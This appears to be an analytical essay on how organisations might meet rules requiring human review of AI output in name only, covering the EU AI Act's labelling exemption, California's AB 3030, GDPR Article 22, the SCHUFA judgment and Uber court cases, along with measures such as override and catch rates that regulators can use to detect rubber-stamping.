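# Hired Humans and AI Output: Meeting Human-Involvement Rules in Name Only

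## Rules that require a human, and how a hired person can meet them on paper

Under many laws, contracts and company policies on artificial intelligence, a person has to read the text, make the decision, sign the document or write the work, and legal duties depend on whether someone did. These rules are becoming more common. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes "keep a human in the loop" as fast becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI. But the organisation that uses the AI system normally chooses and pays the person, which raises the question of whether it can get the legal effect of human involvement by hiring someone who does little of the work.

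A publisher might use an AI system to write 400 articles a day on local politics, health and the economy. The EU's AI Act requires the deployer, meaning the person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional activity, to label such text as AI-generated. This duty does not apply if a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it, so the publisher could hire an editor to open each article in a queue and click "approve". In an eight-hour day without breaks, the editor would have 72 seconds per article, which is enough to skim a few paragraphs but rarely enough to check a figure against its source. The publisher could then release the articles without a label and present the editor's employment contract and 400 time-stamped approvals a day as evidence of human review.

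The European Commission (2026) rules out cursory approval of this kind in its guidelines on the labelling duty, so the publisher is probably breaking the law, though the breach might go undetected.

### What the person does for the rule

The editor's role is to remove a duty to disclose. The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) sets a similar rule for medicine. A clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about their health must add a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human. Neither duty applies if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the message. The act defines eight terms, including "clinic" and "physician's office", but not "read and reviewed". The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), which licenses therapists, listed the disclaimer duty as existing law in August 2026.

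Other rules are stricter for decisions made without a human. British data protection law requires special safeguards, such as a right to contest the result, for solely automated decisions, which are significant decisions about a person taken without meaningful human involvement. According to *Meaningful human involvement*, from the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), employers can either involve a human properly in every decision about every job candidate or let the software decide and apply the safeguards.

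Some laws explicitly require human involvement. Under the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), only a licensed physician or a competent licensed health professional may deny or modify a request for care on grounds of medical necessity. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises the Act as requiring deployers to assign this oversight to competent, trained staff with sufficient authority.

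Professional certification requires a licensed person, such as a doctor, lawyer or engineer, to sign. Other people rely on the signature because the signer is qualified and could lose their career. That reliance is misplaced if the signer never looked at the work. In 2023, for example, the press reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had signed off denials in batches. Finally, some rules require a human author for a right or eligibility, such as copyright or eligibility for a prize. Under these rules the human has to make something, and checking someone else's output, however carefully, may not be enough.

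The pressure to hire a cheap human to meet a rule on paper is greater where the law offers no honest alternative to using a human. A publisher that cannot afford editors can print the label instead, and an employer that cannot spare its managers can apply the safeguards for automated decisions. But an insurer in California that cannot afford doctors has no lawful way to deny care as medically unnecessary.

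### Laundering and its neighbours

Laundering here means passing AI output through a paid intermediary so that it counts as human-reviewed or human-made, even though the person changed or checked little of it. The publisher's editor provides nominal review, or rubber-stamping, which means approving content without engaging with its substance. In substantive review, the content is examined by someone with the knowledge, time, information and authority to change or reject it.

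Laundering can happen without anyone intending it. Most employers in the ICO's inquiry into recruitment software believed that their hiring managers were making the decisions. The evidence suggested otherwise, because managers who faced large numbers of applications were unlikely to look at the low scorers. In one of the regulator's case studies, a manager is trained to review every score but prioritises the candidates whom the software marks green and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes those rejections as solely automated. The manager may well have properly considered the successful candidates in the same process, so laundering can affect only part of a workload.

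Meeting a rule in name only can look like ordinary delegation. A minister signs letters that civil servants drafted, and people accept this because competent people did the work and the minister answers for it. An organisation can delegate drafting to an AI system on the same terms, but not if it also gives up the check that the rule exists to secure. Using outside labour does not shift the duty. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act*, a set of questions and answers, covers organisations whose contractors or freelancers operate a system on their behalf and under their control.

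Ghostwriting misleads readers about which person wrote a book. A celebrity's ghostwritten memoir still meets a rule that requires only a human author, because a person wrote it. If a language model replaces the ghostwriter and the celebrity's name stays on the cover, the memoir no longer meets that rule.

Honest quick review is the practice that critics most easily mistake for laundering. A nurse who reads an AI-drafted message telling a patient that a blood count is normal, with the laboratory result open alongside, can complete a proper review in ten seconds. Unlike the publisher's editor, the nurse would have stopped the message if it had been wrong. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), a taxonomy of human roles around AI systems, makes the related point that a supervisor who watches attentively and changes nothing has no effect on the output, but would have stopped a defective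 one.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the term, by analogy with greenwashing, for talk of a "human in the loop" that puts a system in the best possible light and leaves out uncomfortable facts. They also object to the loop metaphor itself. When a person supervises a robot remotely, information flows from its sensors to the operator and commands flow back to its motors, so the human is in a real loop. A system that scores loan applicants has no such return path. They accept the phrase for machine learning in which human feedback improves the model, but add that nobody designed those loops to provide oversight. For a deployed decision system, they advise asking what effect the human has and what evidence there is of it.

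A company can humanwash without laundering anything, by boasting of its human experts in a brochure when no rule depends on them. The publisher launders without humanwashing, since it says nothing about its editor and benefits from the missing label. The two practices overlap when claiming human involvement brings a legal advantage. Wilson and colleagues observe that certain rights under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) apply only to solely automated decisions, so people may learn "not much" about a decision that involved a human. This is slightly too broad, because people keep the general right to see their own data in either case. They lose the extra information and protection reserved for automated decisions.

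### Being in the loop and overseeing

A human is in the loop when an AI output takes effect only after a person acts on it. Baum and Laux compare this person to a gate. A human on the loop is more like a switch, because the system runs by default and the person can step in. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds the human over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance, and so sees harm to an individual late. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the vocabulary to aviation, where the human prevents accidents, to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises an attack, and to machine learning, where human responses train the model. Because these roles differ so much, the phrase "human in the loop" gives little indication of what a given person does.

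Human oversight is the ability of a person to monitor an AI system, understand it and step in, whether or not that person approves each output. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) say that an overseer needs enough understanding to recognise when to act and enough control to do so, and that oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm rarer or less severe. The publisher's editor is in the loop, because nothing is published until the editor clicks, but does not oversee the AI system. Gaube and colleagues warn about designs that make people responsible without giving them the power to prevent harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who is put in that position to absorb the blame a "moral crumple zone".

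Even a reviewer who has time and authority, and who is neither lazy nor dishonest, may defer to a machine so much that the review becomes nominal. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and discount evidence against it. The ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?* describes users who routinely rely on the output and stop asking whether it might be wrong.

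### What an override rate can show

The override rate is the share of AI outputs that a reviewer changes or rejects, and it can be calculated from system logs with little effort. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer detects. Measuring it requires knowing which outputs were wrong. One way to know is to plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real cases.

Suppose a share *e* of the outputs is wrong, the reviewer catches and overrides a share *c* of those, and needlessly changes a share *f* of the correct ones. Then:

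override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

A low override rate does not by itself prove that review is nominal, because a reviewer who catches every error can have the same rate as one who misses most of them. For example, two reviewers might each check 1,000 articles without overriding a correct one. The first reviewer's system gets 2% of the articles wrong, and the reviewer catches all 20 errors. The second reviewer's system gets 20% wrong, and the reviewer catches only 20 of the 200 errors. Both have an override rate of 2%, but the second reviewer lets 180 errors through.

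Agreement is also ambiguous because counting how often people accept advice does not separate those who agreed independently from those who relied on the machine, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out. Researchers often ask for a decision before they reveal the advice, but *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that even this shows nothing about reliance when the person's first answer matches the machine's. The first answer is still useful to an inspector because it shows that the person judged the case at all. Under the ICO's guidance, routine agreement may make decisions solely automated if the reviewers also cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed the outputs.

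*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI in software testing, takes a stricter position: an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero "is not reviewing". This is right over enough cases, but if the machine errs once in a thousand cases, a reviewer has about an 82% chance of seeing no errors in 200 cases. A record of 200 cases without overrides is then very weak evidence that the operator wasn't reviewing.

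Frequent overriding doesn't show that someone is reviewing well either. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI gave correct advice 75% of the time, and overrides were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to fix one. Someone who overrode at random would introduce three times as many errors as they fixed, because correct advice was three times as common as incorrect advice. So the participants had at best a modest ability to tell good advice from bad. Different interfaces changed how often they followed the AI but did not improve that ability. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) makes the same ability central to its definition of appropriate reliance.

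### The argument in four premises

The suspicion about the publisher can now take the form of an argument:

1. A person's presence, or a record of it, is enough to meet the rule.
2. Hiring that person costs less than the duty avoided.
3. Under the conditions of the job, the person changes little.
4. The enforcer cannot tell this from real review.

If all four hold, the organisation satisfies the rule and defeats its purpose.

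Whether a human's presence is enough depends on the rule's wording and on who interprets it. On Baum and Laux's reading, the text of Article 22 of the GDPR requires only that a human be present in the decision chain, so a perfunctory human check can satisfy it. British law now requires "meaningful human involvement". The ICO's draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) says that a trained reviewer with authority to alter the outcome should consider the relevant data in every decision, and that occasional spot checks are not enough. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reports a similar position in the European Commission's draft guidelines, under which a system stays in the EU's high-risk class if the person assigned to review its output cannot in fact overturn it.

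Under standards like these, which require substantive human involvement, a publisher that hires someone only to meet the rule on paper is breaking the law, and the main question becomes whether it will be caught. Practice may also lag behind the wording. A draft impact assessment by the ICO (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. California's rule leaves "read and reviewed" undefined and looks easier to meet just by having a person present, though a court or medical board could read it strictly.

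On cost, some invented figures help. If the publisher's editor costs €300 a day, 400 approvals come to 75 cents each. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, the editor manages 24 articles and each costs €12.50. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, describes the same squeeze: meaningful oversight consumes the time and expertise that automation was supposed to free. But the publisher could also just print the label. Nominal review beats labelling only if

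wages + (chance of getting caught × penalty) < cost of the duty avoided.

A label costs almost nothing to print, so the cost of the duty is mostly lost revenue from the readers and advertisers it drives away. The fine can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small and medium-sized firms, whichever is lower). For a large publisher, a 1% chance of a €15 million fine is an expected cost of €150,000, about two years of the editor's wages. Hiring a person to avoid the duty may not save money if the duty is cheap to meet, the person is expensive or the penalty is credible. For a Californian clinic, for example, a few lines of disclaimer may well cost less than a minute of a physician's time.

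If the machine is nearly always right, it is harmless for the person to change little. The harm comes from errors that a substantive review would have stopped, and there are reasons to expect such errors to get through. Green (2021) surveyed 40 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and found evidence that people are unable to perform the oversight such policies ask of them. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, reports repeated warnings that review becomes a formality when reviewers have too much to do or the output reads too smoothly. The policing paper adds that general-purpose AI takes over the analysis itself, which leaves the reviewer without a separate task to judge from. These findings don't establish that review fails in a particular workplace. If reviewers there caught a high share of deliberately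 planted errors while working at their normal pace, that would show their review was substantive.

Detection is the hardest to assess from outside. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep up the appearance of control, and warns that a recorded review may be poor evidence that anyone could have stopped a harmful course of events. But an enforcer can ask for more than the record of approvals. The ICO found rubber-stamping when it looked at how employers handled low scorers. Its audit toolkit, *Human review*, calls for a log of overrides with reasons, manageable caseloads and checks on reviews outsourced to a third party, and it suggests mystery-shopping exercises with deliberately misleading information. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) proposes considering correction rates together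 with time spent, reasons for rejection and reviews of individual cases. In the publisher's case, the time stamps alone would be hard to explain.

All of this depends on someone with access asking. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* expects that until late 2027, contracts will settle whether the human fallback behind an AI service is real, if anything does. Green would shift the burden of proof to government agencies, which would have to support their proposed human oversight with empirical evidence and win public approval for it before adopting an algorithm.

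## Human review as an exemption from labelling AI-written text

The publisher with 400 articles a day hopes to avoid a label required by Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026 and covers AI-written or AI-altered text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Text is exempt if it has "undergone a process of human review or editorial control" and a natural or legal person holds editorial responsibility for it. A company is a legal person, so it can meet the second condition with almost no effort. Whether the exemption requires any real work therefore depends on what counts as review or control.

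Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026), matters of public interest include politics, public health, consumer safety and any economic, scientific or cultural development open to public debate. An AI-written summary of a reporter's article on a town council decision therefore needs a label unless someone reviews it, and the same rule applies to a weather service's AI-written storm warning on social media. Fantasy novels and most product descriptions don't need a label. The review exemption covers only text, so a deep fake, which is an AI-made image, recording or video that could pass for authentic, must be disclosed even if an editor has checked it carefully.

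Fines for small and medium-sized firms are capped at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is lower, so a content business with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €60,000. On the invented figures used earlier, an editor who clicks "approve" all day costs about €75,000 a year, and a 1% chance of the maximum fine adds an expected €600. Nominal review would therefore be profitable for this business if a label drove away more than about 4% of its revenue. The editor's wage is a far bigger deterrent than the fine. Authorities also consider whether a breach was intentional, and a publisher that hired someone just to click "approve" would find that hard to deny.

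### What the Commission counts as review

The Commission defines human review as deliberate examination of a text's substance by one or more people with relevant knowledge of the subject and professional judgement. These reviewers must at least check the facts. The Commission gives academic peer review as one example. Editorial control is the power to approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds, and a responsible editor must exercise that power in practice.

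Human review does not include spelling and grammar checks, automated review, the mere existence of an editorial policy, or approval by someone who has not engaged with the substance. In one of the Commission's failing examples, which is similar to the publisher with 400 articles a day, a second AI system reviews and edits the articles, and a human editor glances at the grammar before they go out.

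The examples that qualify for the exemption seem less demanding than the definition. In one, a public official approves an AI-generated safety warning before it reaches citizens. In another, a listed company's own compliance staff review its AI-written sustainability report, so the reviewer evidently doesn't have to be independent of the publisher. The Commission also doesn't say how much the official must do before approving the warning, which may be sensible, since a long fact-check could delay a flood warning.

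The Commission tightened the test over the summer. Its May consultation draft (European Commission, 2026) already ruled out cursory approval, but it mentioned fact-checking only under editorial control and automated review only in an example. The final text may have loosened the test in one respect, because it requires reviewers to have "knowledge" where the draft required relevant "competence". A medical student may know a good deal about a drug without being competent to advise on it, so the change could admit more reviewers, although they still need professional judgement.

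The Commission also added a rule to the final guidelines that any substantive AI intervention after the human review voids the exemption. For example, if a language model rewrites the opening of an article after an editor has approved it, no human has examined the version that readers get, and the Commission treats the text as AI-generated again. An automatic spelling correction presumably does not void the exemption. But many publishers use software to produce summaries and translations after the editor has finished, and each of those needs a label or its own review.

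Whoever holds editorial responsibility must also bear ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. The Commission wants their identity and contact details to be easy to find, such as in a website's legal information. A company name or job title is enough, so readers may learn who is responsible for an article without learning who read it, or whether anyone did. Article 50(4) itself requires only that someone hold editorial responsibility, and the expectation that publishers will name them comes from the guidelines and a code of practice.

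The guidelines do not bind courts, and the Commission itself says that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. A publisher could argue that an editor only has to open each article, because the Act requires "a process of human review" but sets no standard for it. The Commission's reading seems more likely to prevail, because EU courts tend to read exceptions narrowly and little of the labelling duty would remain if opening an article were enough. Law firms are already advising clients on the basis of the Commission's reading. Stephenson Harwood warns that a cursory check will not do, and William Fry expects publishers to need documented editorial workflows.

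### What a publisher has to write down

The paperwork is lighter than that advice suggests. In June, the Commission published the final European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drew up, as Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, explains. Companies can choose whether to sign it. A signatory that wants to use the review exemption must have a policy for human review or editorial control, and its records must contain two things:

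- the name, role and contact details of the person or company with editorial responsibility
- an overview of the organisational measures and staff that it has assigned to make review adequate

Signatories do not have to document individual reviews. They may choose to record more about how the review worked or what the AI system did.

An inspector can still use the staffing overview to estimate how much time editors have for each article. If it lists one editor for 400 new articles a day, that editor has 72 seconds per article in an eight-hour day. With five editors, the figure rises to six minutes, which could mean genuine review of short articles or skimming of long ones. The Code doesn't require any record that would show which.

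Media companies that already follow editorial standards under media law or self-regulation can apply their existing procedures. This spares newspapers a second layer of compliance and keeps officials away from editorial decisions and journalists' sources. The risk is that newsrooms keep the same procedure as they publish more. Requiring an editor to approve every article may have meant a careful read at 20 articles a day, but it can mean very little at 400. The Commission excludes cursory approval and makes no exception for media companies, but its guidelines also leave their existing procedures and standards untouched, so such a company could argue that its procedure still qualifies.

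Signing the Code has practical benefits. Authorities will focus on whether signatories have followed it, and they may reduce a fine for a company that kept its commitments. Companies that don't sign should expect more requests for information, and the Commission expects them to explain how their own measures compare with the Code's. In the guidelines, the Commission calls adherence a "legally certain" way to demonstrate compliance, but under the Code itself adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, also does not consider adherence a guarantee, and expects much to depend on how national authorities assess compliance.

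### Three hard cases

A health website pays a freelance doctor €2 to review each AI-written article, and the doctor spends 90 seconds on each. The guidelines don't require reviewers to be employees, and a doctor has relevant knowledge, at least within their own field. But at an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, the doctor reads only 360 words in 90 seconds, so a 600-word article is published with its ending unread and its facts unchecked. The pay encourages this, because the doctor earns €80 an hour by reviewing forty articles but would earn €6 an hour by spending 20 minutes on each. Unless the articles are only a few lines long, the website has to label them as AI-written.

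The doctor might instead read four of the forty articles properly and approve the rest without examining them. Only the four articles read properly qualify under the Commission's definition. The exemption applies to content that has undergone the process of review, and the other 36 have not. The website could reply that a "process" allows sampling, as quality control in a factory does, but that argument is weak for the same reason.

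**An outside editor who may only suggest changes.** This editor knows the subject, reads every article and checks the facts, but the publisher decides what to do with the comments. The editor lacks editorial control, which requires the power to approve, alter or reject. But the Commission's definition of human review does not mention that power, and its example of academic peer review also suggests that the power isn't needed, since peer reviewers normally advise while a journal's editor decides. The arrangement therefore probably qualifies as human review, provided that someone at the publisher considers the comments.

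The publisher's claim to the exemption looks much weaker if it ignores the editor's comments. If an article is published with a false figure that the editor flagged, it has undergone human review on a literal reading of the rule, but an authority would have good reason to object that the review had no chance of affecting what readers saw. A publisher could also lose the exemption in a more ordinary way, by pasting the editor's comments into a language model and publishing the corrected version. If the AI makes substantive changes after the review, the exemption no longer applies until a person reads the article again.

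Suppose a tax lawyer spends half an hour comparing an AI-written guide with the current statute, finds no mistakes and changes nothing. This counts as human review because the Commission requires reviewers to examine the text, but not to change it. The review is hard to prove, however. In a publishing system, the lawyer's approval looks the same as that of someone who never opened the guide, and the Code does not require publishers to keep anything that would distinguish the two. A prudent lawyer would keep brief notes of the provisions checked, if only for self-protection.

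### Review for sale

Businesses treated the exemption as something to qualify for as soon as the labelling duty started. On 3 August, Montti (2026), in *EU Commission Article 50 AI Transparency Law Has Four Exemptions*, presented the law to search-marketing publishers as offering four ways out of labelling. Three weeks later, the editing company Proofed published *Your EU AI Content Needs Human Review* (2026), which describes the duty and the fines and then tells readers, "There is a way around this, however." The company offers a free audit of a client's editorial process and, for clients who need it, a "managed editorial layer" that does the reviewing for them.

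Proofed tells customers that skimming for typos is not enough, and that a marketing coordinator cannot sign off an article on drug interactions. Its test has four parts: a reviewer with relevant expertise reads the text for substance, the reviewer can reject it or require changes, an identifiable person or organisation is accountable, and a record shows that the review happened.

The article is less reliable as a guide to the law. Proofed says that a reviewer who can only suggest changes does not qualify, although the Commission requires the power to reject only for editorial control. It also says that every review must be recorded, which the Code expressly does not require. And it quotes the higher cap on fines but omits the lower one for small firms, many of which are its likely customers. All three points make the exemption look harder to obtain or riskier to get wrong, which suits a company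 that sells help with it. Its advice to keep records is still prudent, because an authority may ask any publisher to justify a missing label.

Proofed also assures clients that they need not slow production, because a review layer can "carry the current volume". At the 20 minutes per article assumed earlier, reviewing 400 articles a day would take 17 editors and cost about €5,100 a day. A publisher might well pay that rate for a few high-value texts, such as investor reports or medical guides, but would be unlikely to pay it for hundreds of cheap articles when a label is free. A vendor who quotes a small fraction of that price is probably selling something closer to the forty-an-hour doctor's review. Proofed's article shows that companies sell review as a way to avoid the label, but it gives no reading times or catch rates by which to judge the quality of that review.

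The firm also cites a Stanford study in which telling readers that AI had written a policy text did not make the text meaningfully less persuasive. If this holds more widely, publishers have less to fear from a label and less reason to pay for human review to avoid one. But readers who find an article persuasive might still cancel their subscriptions because AI wrote it.

### "Read and reviewed" in California

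California adopted a similar exemption in medicine earlier. According to *State Member Board Briefs* (2025), AB 3030 has applied since 1 January 2025 and exempts messages that a provider has "read and reviewed". The use of both verbs suggests that reading alone is presumably not enough, but the act sets no minimum for fact-checking and does not exclude cursory approval.

California is stricter than the EU about who may review AI-written text. The reviewer must hold a licence or certificate under the state's healing-arts laws, and so has a career to lose. But the act does not require the licence to cover the message's subject. Read literally, it would let a dental hygienist clear an AI-written explanation of chemotherapy results, whereas the Commission would ask for knowledge of the subject. A licensing board might still discipline the hygienist for acting outside the profession's scope, so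 a clinic that saves money this way could be putting its reviewer at risk.

The exemption matters mainly for letters, emails and portal messages. A clinic that runs a live chatbot must display the notice throughout the conversation unless a provider reads each reply before it is sent, which would defeat the purpose of a chatbot.

In April, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 3030* (2024) proposed amendments under which a reviewed message would still have carried a notice that AI had generated it and a human had reviewed it. By August, the Medical Board of California (2024) was listing a full exemption for reviewed messages among the bill's recent amendments. That month, Farouk and Soares (2024), lobbyists for the state's hospital and medical associations, wrote in a letter that both groups were neutral on the amended bill and that patients want to know whether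 messages really came from their doctors or from AI. The act as passed does not require patients to be told that AI generated a reviewed message.

Lawyers at Sheppard Mullin, writing on LexBlog, warned that the human review could become a rubber stamp and give patients a false sense of security. Later proposals have been more specific. AB 1979, a bill described in the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), would require anyone approving an AI-based clinical decision to exercise independent professional judgement.

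### What the exemption protects and what it rewards

The best argument for the exemption is that it protects ordinary editing. A reporter may use AI to turn notes on a council meeting into a draft, correct it against a recording and pass it to an editor who checks the figures. Readers still get what they would have had ten years ago, a text that competent people checked and that a newspaper takes responsibility for. If it had to carry the same label as an unreviewed article from a content farm, the label would do little to help readers decide which of the two to distrust. Publishers would also lose a reason to pay for checking, because they would have to label the text either way.

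This defence assumes that the label warns readers about unchecked text, but the Code's drafters write that disclosure is meant to inform people about a text's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness. Even a careful human review doesn't change that origin. If readers are entitled to know where a text came from, the exemption lets publishers withhold information they are owed. It makes sense only if what matters is whether a person checked the text and takes responsibility for it, and then it depends heavily on the check being real.

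The exemption also makes a missing label ambiguous. An unlabelled article may have been written by a person, written by AI and carefully edited, or written by AI and approved by someone who just clicked a button. Readers can't tell which, so publishers that review AI text carefully get no visible credit for it, and dishonest publishers can pass as careful ones.

California's abandoned notice, "Written by AI, reviewed by a human", would have dealt with much of this by telling readers about both the AI and the review. A publisher that hired a nominal reviewer could claim human review but could not hide its use of AI. It would also be making a specific public claim, which is easier to challenge than silence. Careful newsrooms would be at a disadvantage, because even their heavily edited articles would carry a label that some readers hold against them. The notice still seems justified for patient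 messages, because patients want to know who wrote to them, but the case is less clear for newspapers.

### Enforcement so far

Constantin (2026), in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*, described August as the point when the AI Act moved from principle to enforcement. Four months later, no authority appears to have announced a fine or decision under Article 50, so the Commission's definition of review has yet to be tested against a real publisher. In California, health facilities face penalties of up to $25,000 per violation of AB 3030, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2024), while physicians answer to their medical boards. It is unclear whether any clinic or doctor has been penalized.

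In the EU, national market surveillance authorities handle most cases, and they can act on their own initiative or after a complaint. They must first notice that an unlabelled article came from an AI system. A separate duty should help, because companies that provide generative AI systems must mark the output in a form that software can detect. Under the Code, this includes a hidden watermark in texts of more than about 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. Systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The Code's drafters concede that watermarks are less reliable in plain text, and providers may restrict the detection tools to verified experts. But an authority that finds a watermark in an unlabelled article on public health has a reason to ask who reviewed it.

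An authority cannot tell from a watermark whether anyone reviewed the text. To find out, it needs the publisher's records of staffing and freelance payments, or a witness. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain, including the editor whose job was to click "approve".

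## When a person's involvement takes a decision out of the rules on automation

Data protection law dealt with nominal reviewers long before the labelling rules existed, and courts and regulators have ruled on cases involving real companies. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a loan or rejecting a job application can be such a decision. In *Explaining automated decision-making*, Rijo (2026) traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour solely on automated processing.

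Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the outcome. It must also give "meaningful information about the logic involved". Rijo reports that, since an EU ruling of February 2025, this means explaining the procedure and principles the company actually applied. A company that claims trade secrecy must take the matter to an authority or a court rather than refuse to answer.

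The prohibition and these extra duties apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company avoids them if a person takes the decision. For example, a bank can reduce its obligations by having an employee sign off on refusals based on a credit score. This can be proper, because an employee who weighs up the application gives the applicant the human judgement that Article 22 is meant to secure. If the employee only clicks to approve, the applicant keeps their rights in law but may lose them in practice, because they cannot see what the employee did.

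### From token reviewers to decisive scores

The text of Article 22 sets no standard for human involvement, so Baum and Laux thought a perfunctory check could satisfy it. European regulators have taken a stricter view since 2017. As the Dutch legal scholar Metikoš (2023) summarises their guidelines in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, human involvement must be more than symbolic, and the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Under the guidelines, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, for example by having an employee routinely apply automated profiles without influencing the result. In 2019 the ICO restated the position for Britain, requiring reviewers to weigh up and interpret a recommendation.

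The EU's highest court reached a similar result by another route. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders a score that predicts whether a person will repay. A woman known in the case as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her, and she asked the agency what information it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions. On SCHUFA's account, the lender had made the decision but could not explain the score, because it had not calculated it.

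The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) rejected that account in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. The judges held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges reasoned that if only the bank's final act counted, there would be a risk of circumventing Article 22, and the applicant would have nobody to ask for the logic behind the score. A commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counts as a decision because of the German court's factual finding.

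The judgment gives an inspector a second way to examine the role of a bank employee who signs refusals. Under the regulators' guidelines, the inspector has to establish whether the employee engaged with each file. Under the SCHUFA reasoning, the inspector can compare scores with outcomes. If the bank refuses nearly everyone below a threshold, the agency may well have taken the decision before the employee opened the file. The inspector can make this comparison from the bank's ordinary records, without reconstructing how long the employee spent reading.

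The comparison can mislead, though. A conscientious employee may refuse most people with poor scores because most of them also have unpaid debts and low incomes. The CJEU did not have to distinguish agreeing with a score from relying on it, because it accepted the German court's finding. It also set no threshold for "strongly". A bank that refuses 98% of low scorers is close to the facts of the case, but one that refuses 70% may not be.

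It is also unclear whether the judgment covers a score that is produced and used within one company. The judges stressed that three parties were involved, so a narrow reading would have left the applicant without an explanation from anyone. An employer that runs its own hiring software and employs the manager who uses it can explain both the score and the decision. A court might still treat the employer's score as the decision, but the CJEU did not have to settle that. Within one company, it is still safer to ask whether the manager played a real part in the decision.

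### Uber's risk team in court

That question came before the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which ruled on 4 April 2023 in three cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one, Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber argued that software first looked for fraud using dozens of rules, and that two members of its operational risk team then took the final decision. It said internal protocols required these employees to analyse facts beyond those the software had given them.

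Uber's process appeared better than that of the publisher's editor with 400 articles a day, since two employees reviewed each case under written instructions to look further. The court was still not persuaded for three of the four drivers, because Uber had not explained how the employees influenced the outcome and the judges saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or given them a chance to respond. *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), a summary by the EU agency Eurofound, reports that the court considered the reviews "only a symbolic act".

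The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber said it had held a personal interview with the driver before closing the account, and nobody disputed this. The court found it plausible enough that a human had really intervened.

Uber's failure to show what its reviewers had contributed was enough for the court, which did not have to find that they were idle. A protocol describing what the reviewers should have done did not make up for the missing evidence. A company that passes off automated decisions as human ones therefore runs a real risk in court, because it has to produce evidence of work that nobody did. The same approach can also hurt a company whose employees review decisions carefully but keep no record of it.

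However, an interview is an imperfect sign of substantive review. An employee who spends an hour comparing a driver's routes with the fares may judge the case better than one who reads out an accusation over the phone, but only the phone call produces the kind of evidence that helped Uber. Companies could respond by scheduling short calls after the outcome is already decided. Even so, a call is harder to make meaningless than a click, because the driver can mention something the software could not know, such as a closed road that explains a detour.

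The finding also determined who could demand an explanation. According to BDK Advokati, the court held that Uber had wrongly refused information to the three drivers but not to the fourth. Metikoš explains that the court limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. Where the right applied, the companies could not withhold everything on the grounds of trade secrets. They had to disclose the factors behind a decision and their weight at an aggregate level, in enough detail for the driver to understand the reasons.

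Metikoš finds the court's narrow reading understandable but prefers the Austrian data protection authority's, which in 2020 granted a request for information even though the decision was not fully automated. He argues that software can play a crucial part in a decision that a human formally takes, and that the person affected has the same interest in understanding that decision. Under the Austrian reading, a company would also gain less from a nominal reviewer, because it might still escape the prohibition on automated decisions but would have to explain its software.

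### The €825 million fine

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about drivers. The case began with a complaint to the French authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. It concerned temporary suspensions for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanent deactivations for low ratings. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the finding to the "complete absence of human intervention". Because the case did not involve a token reviewer, the fine gives no guidance on how much a reviewer must do.

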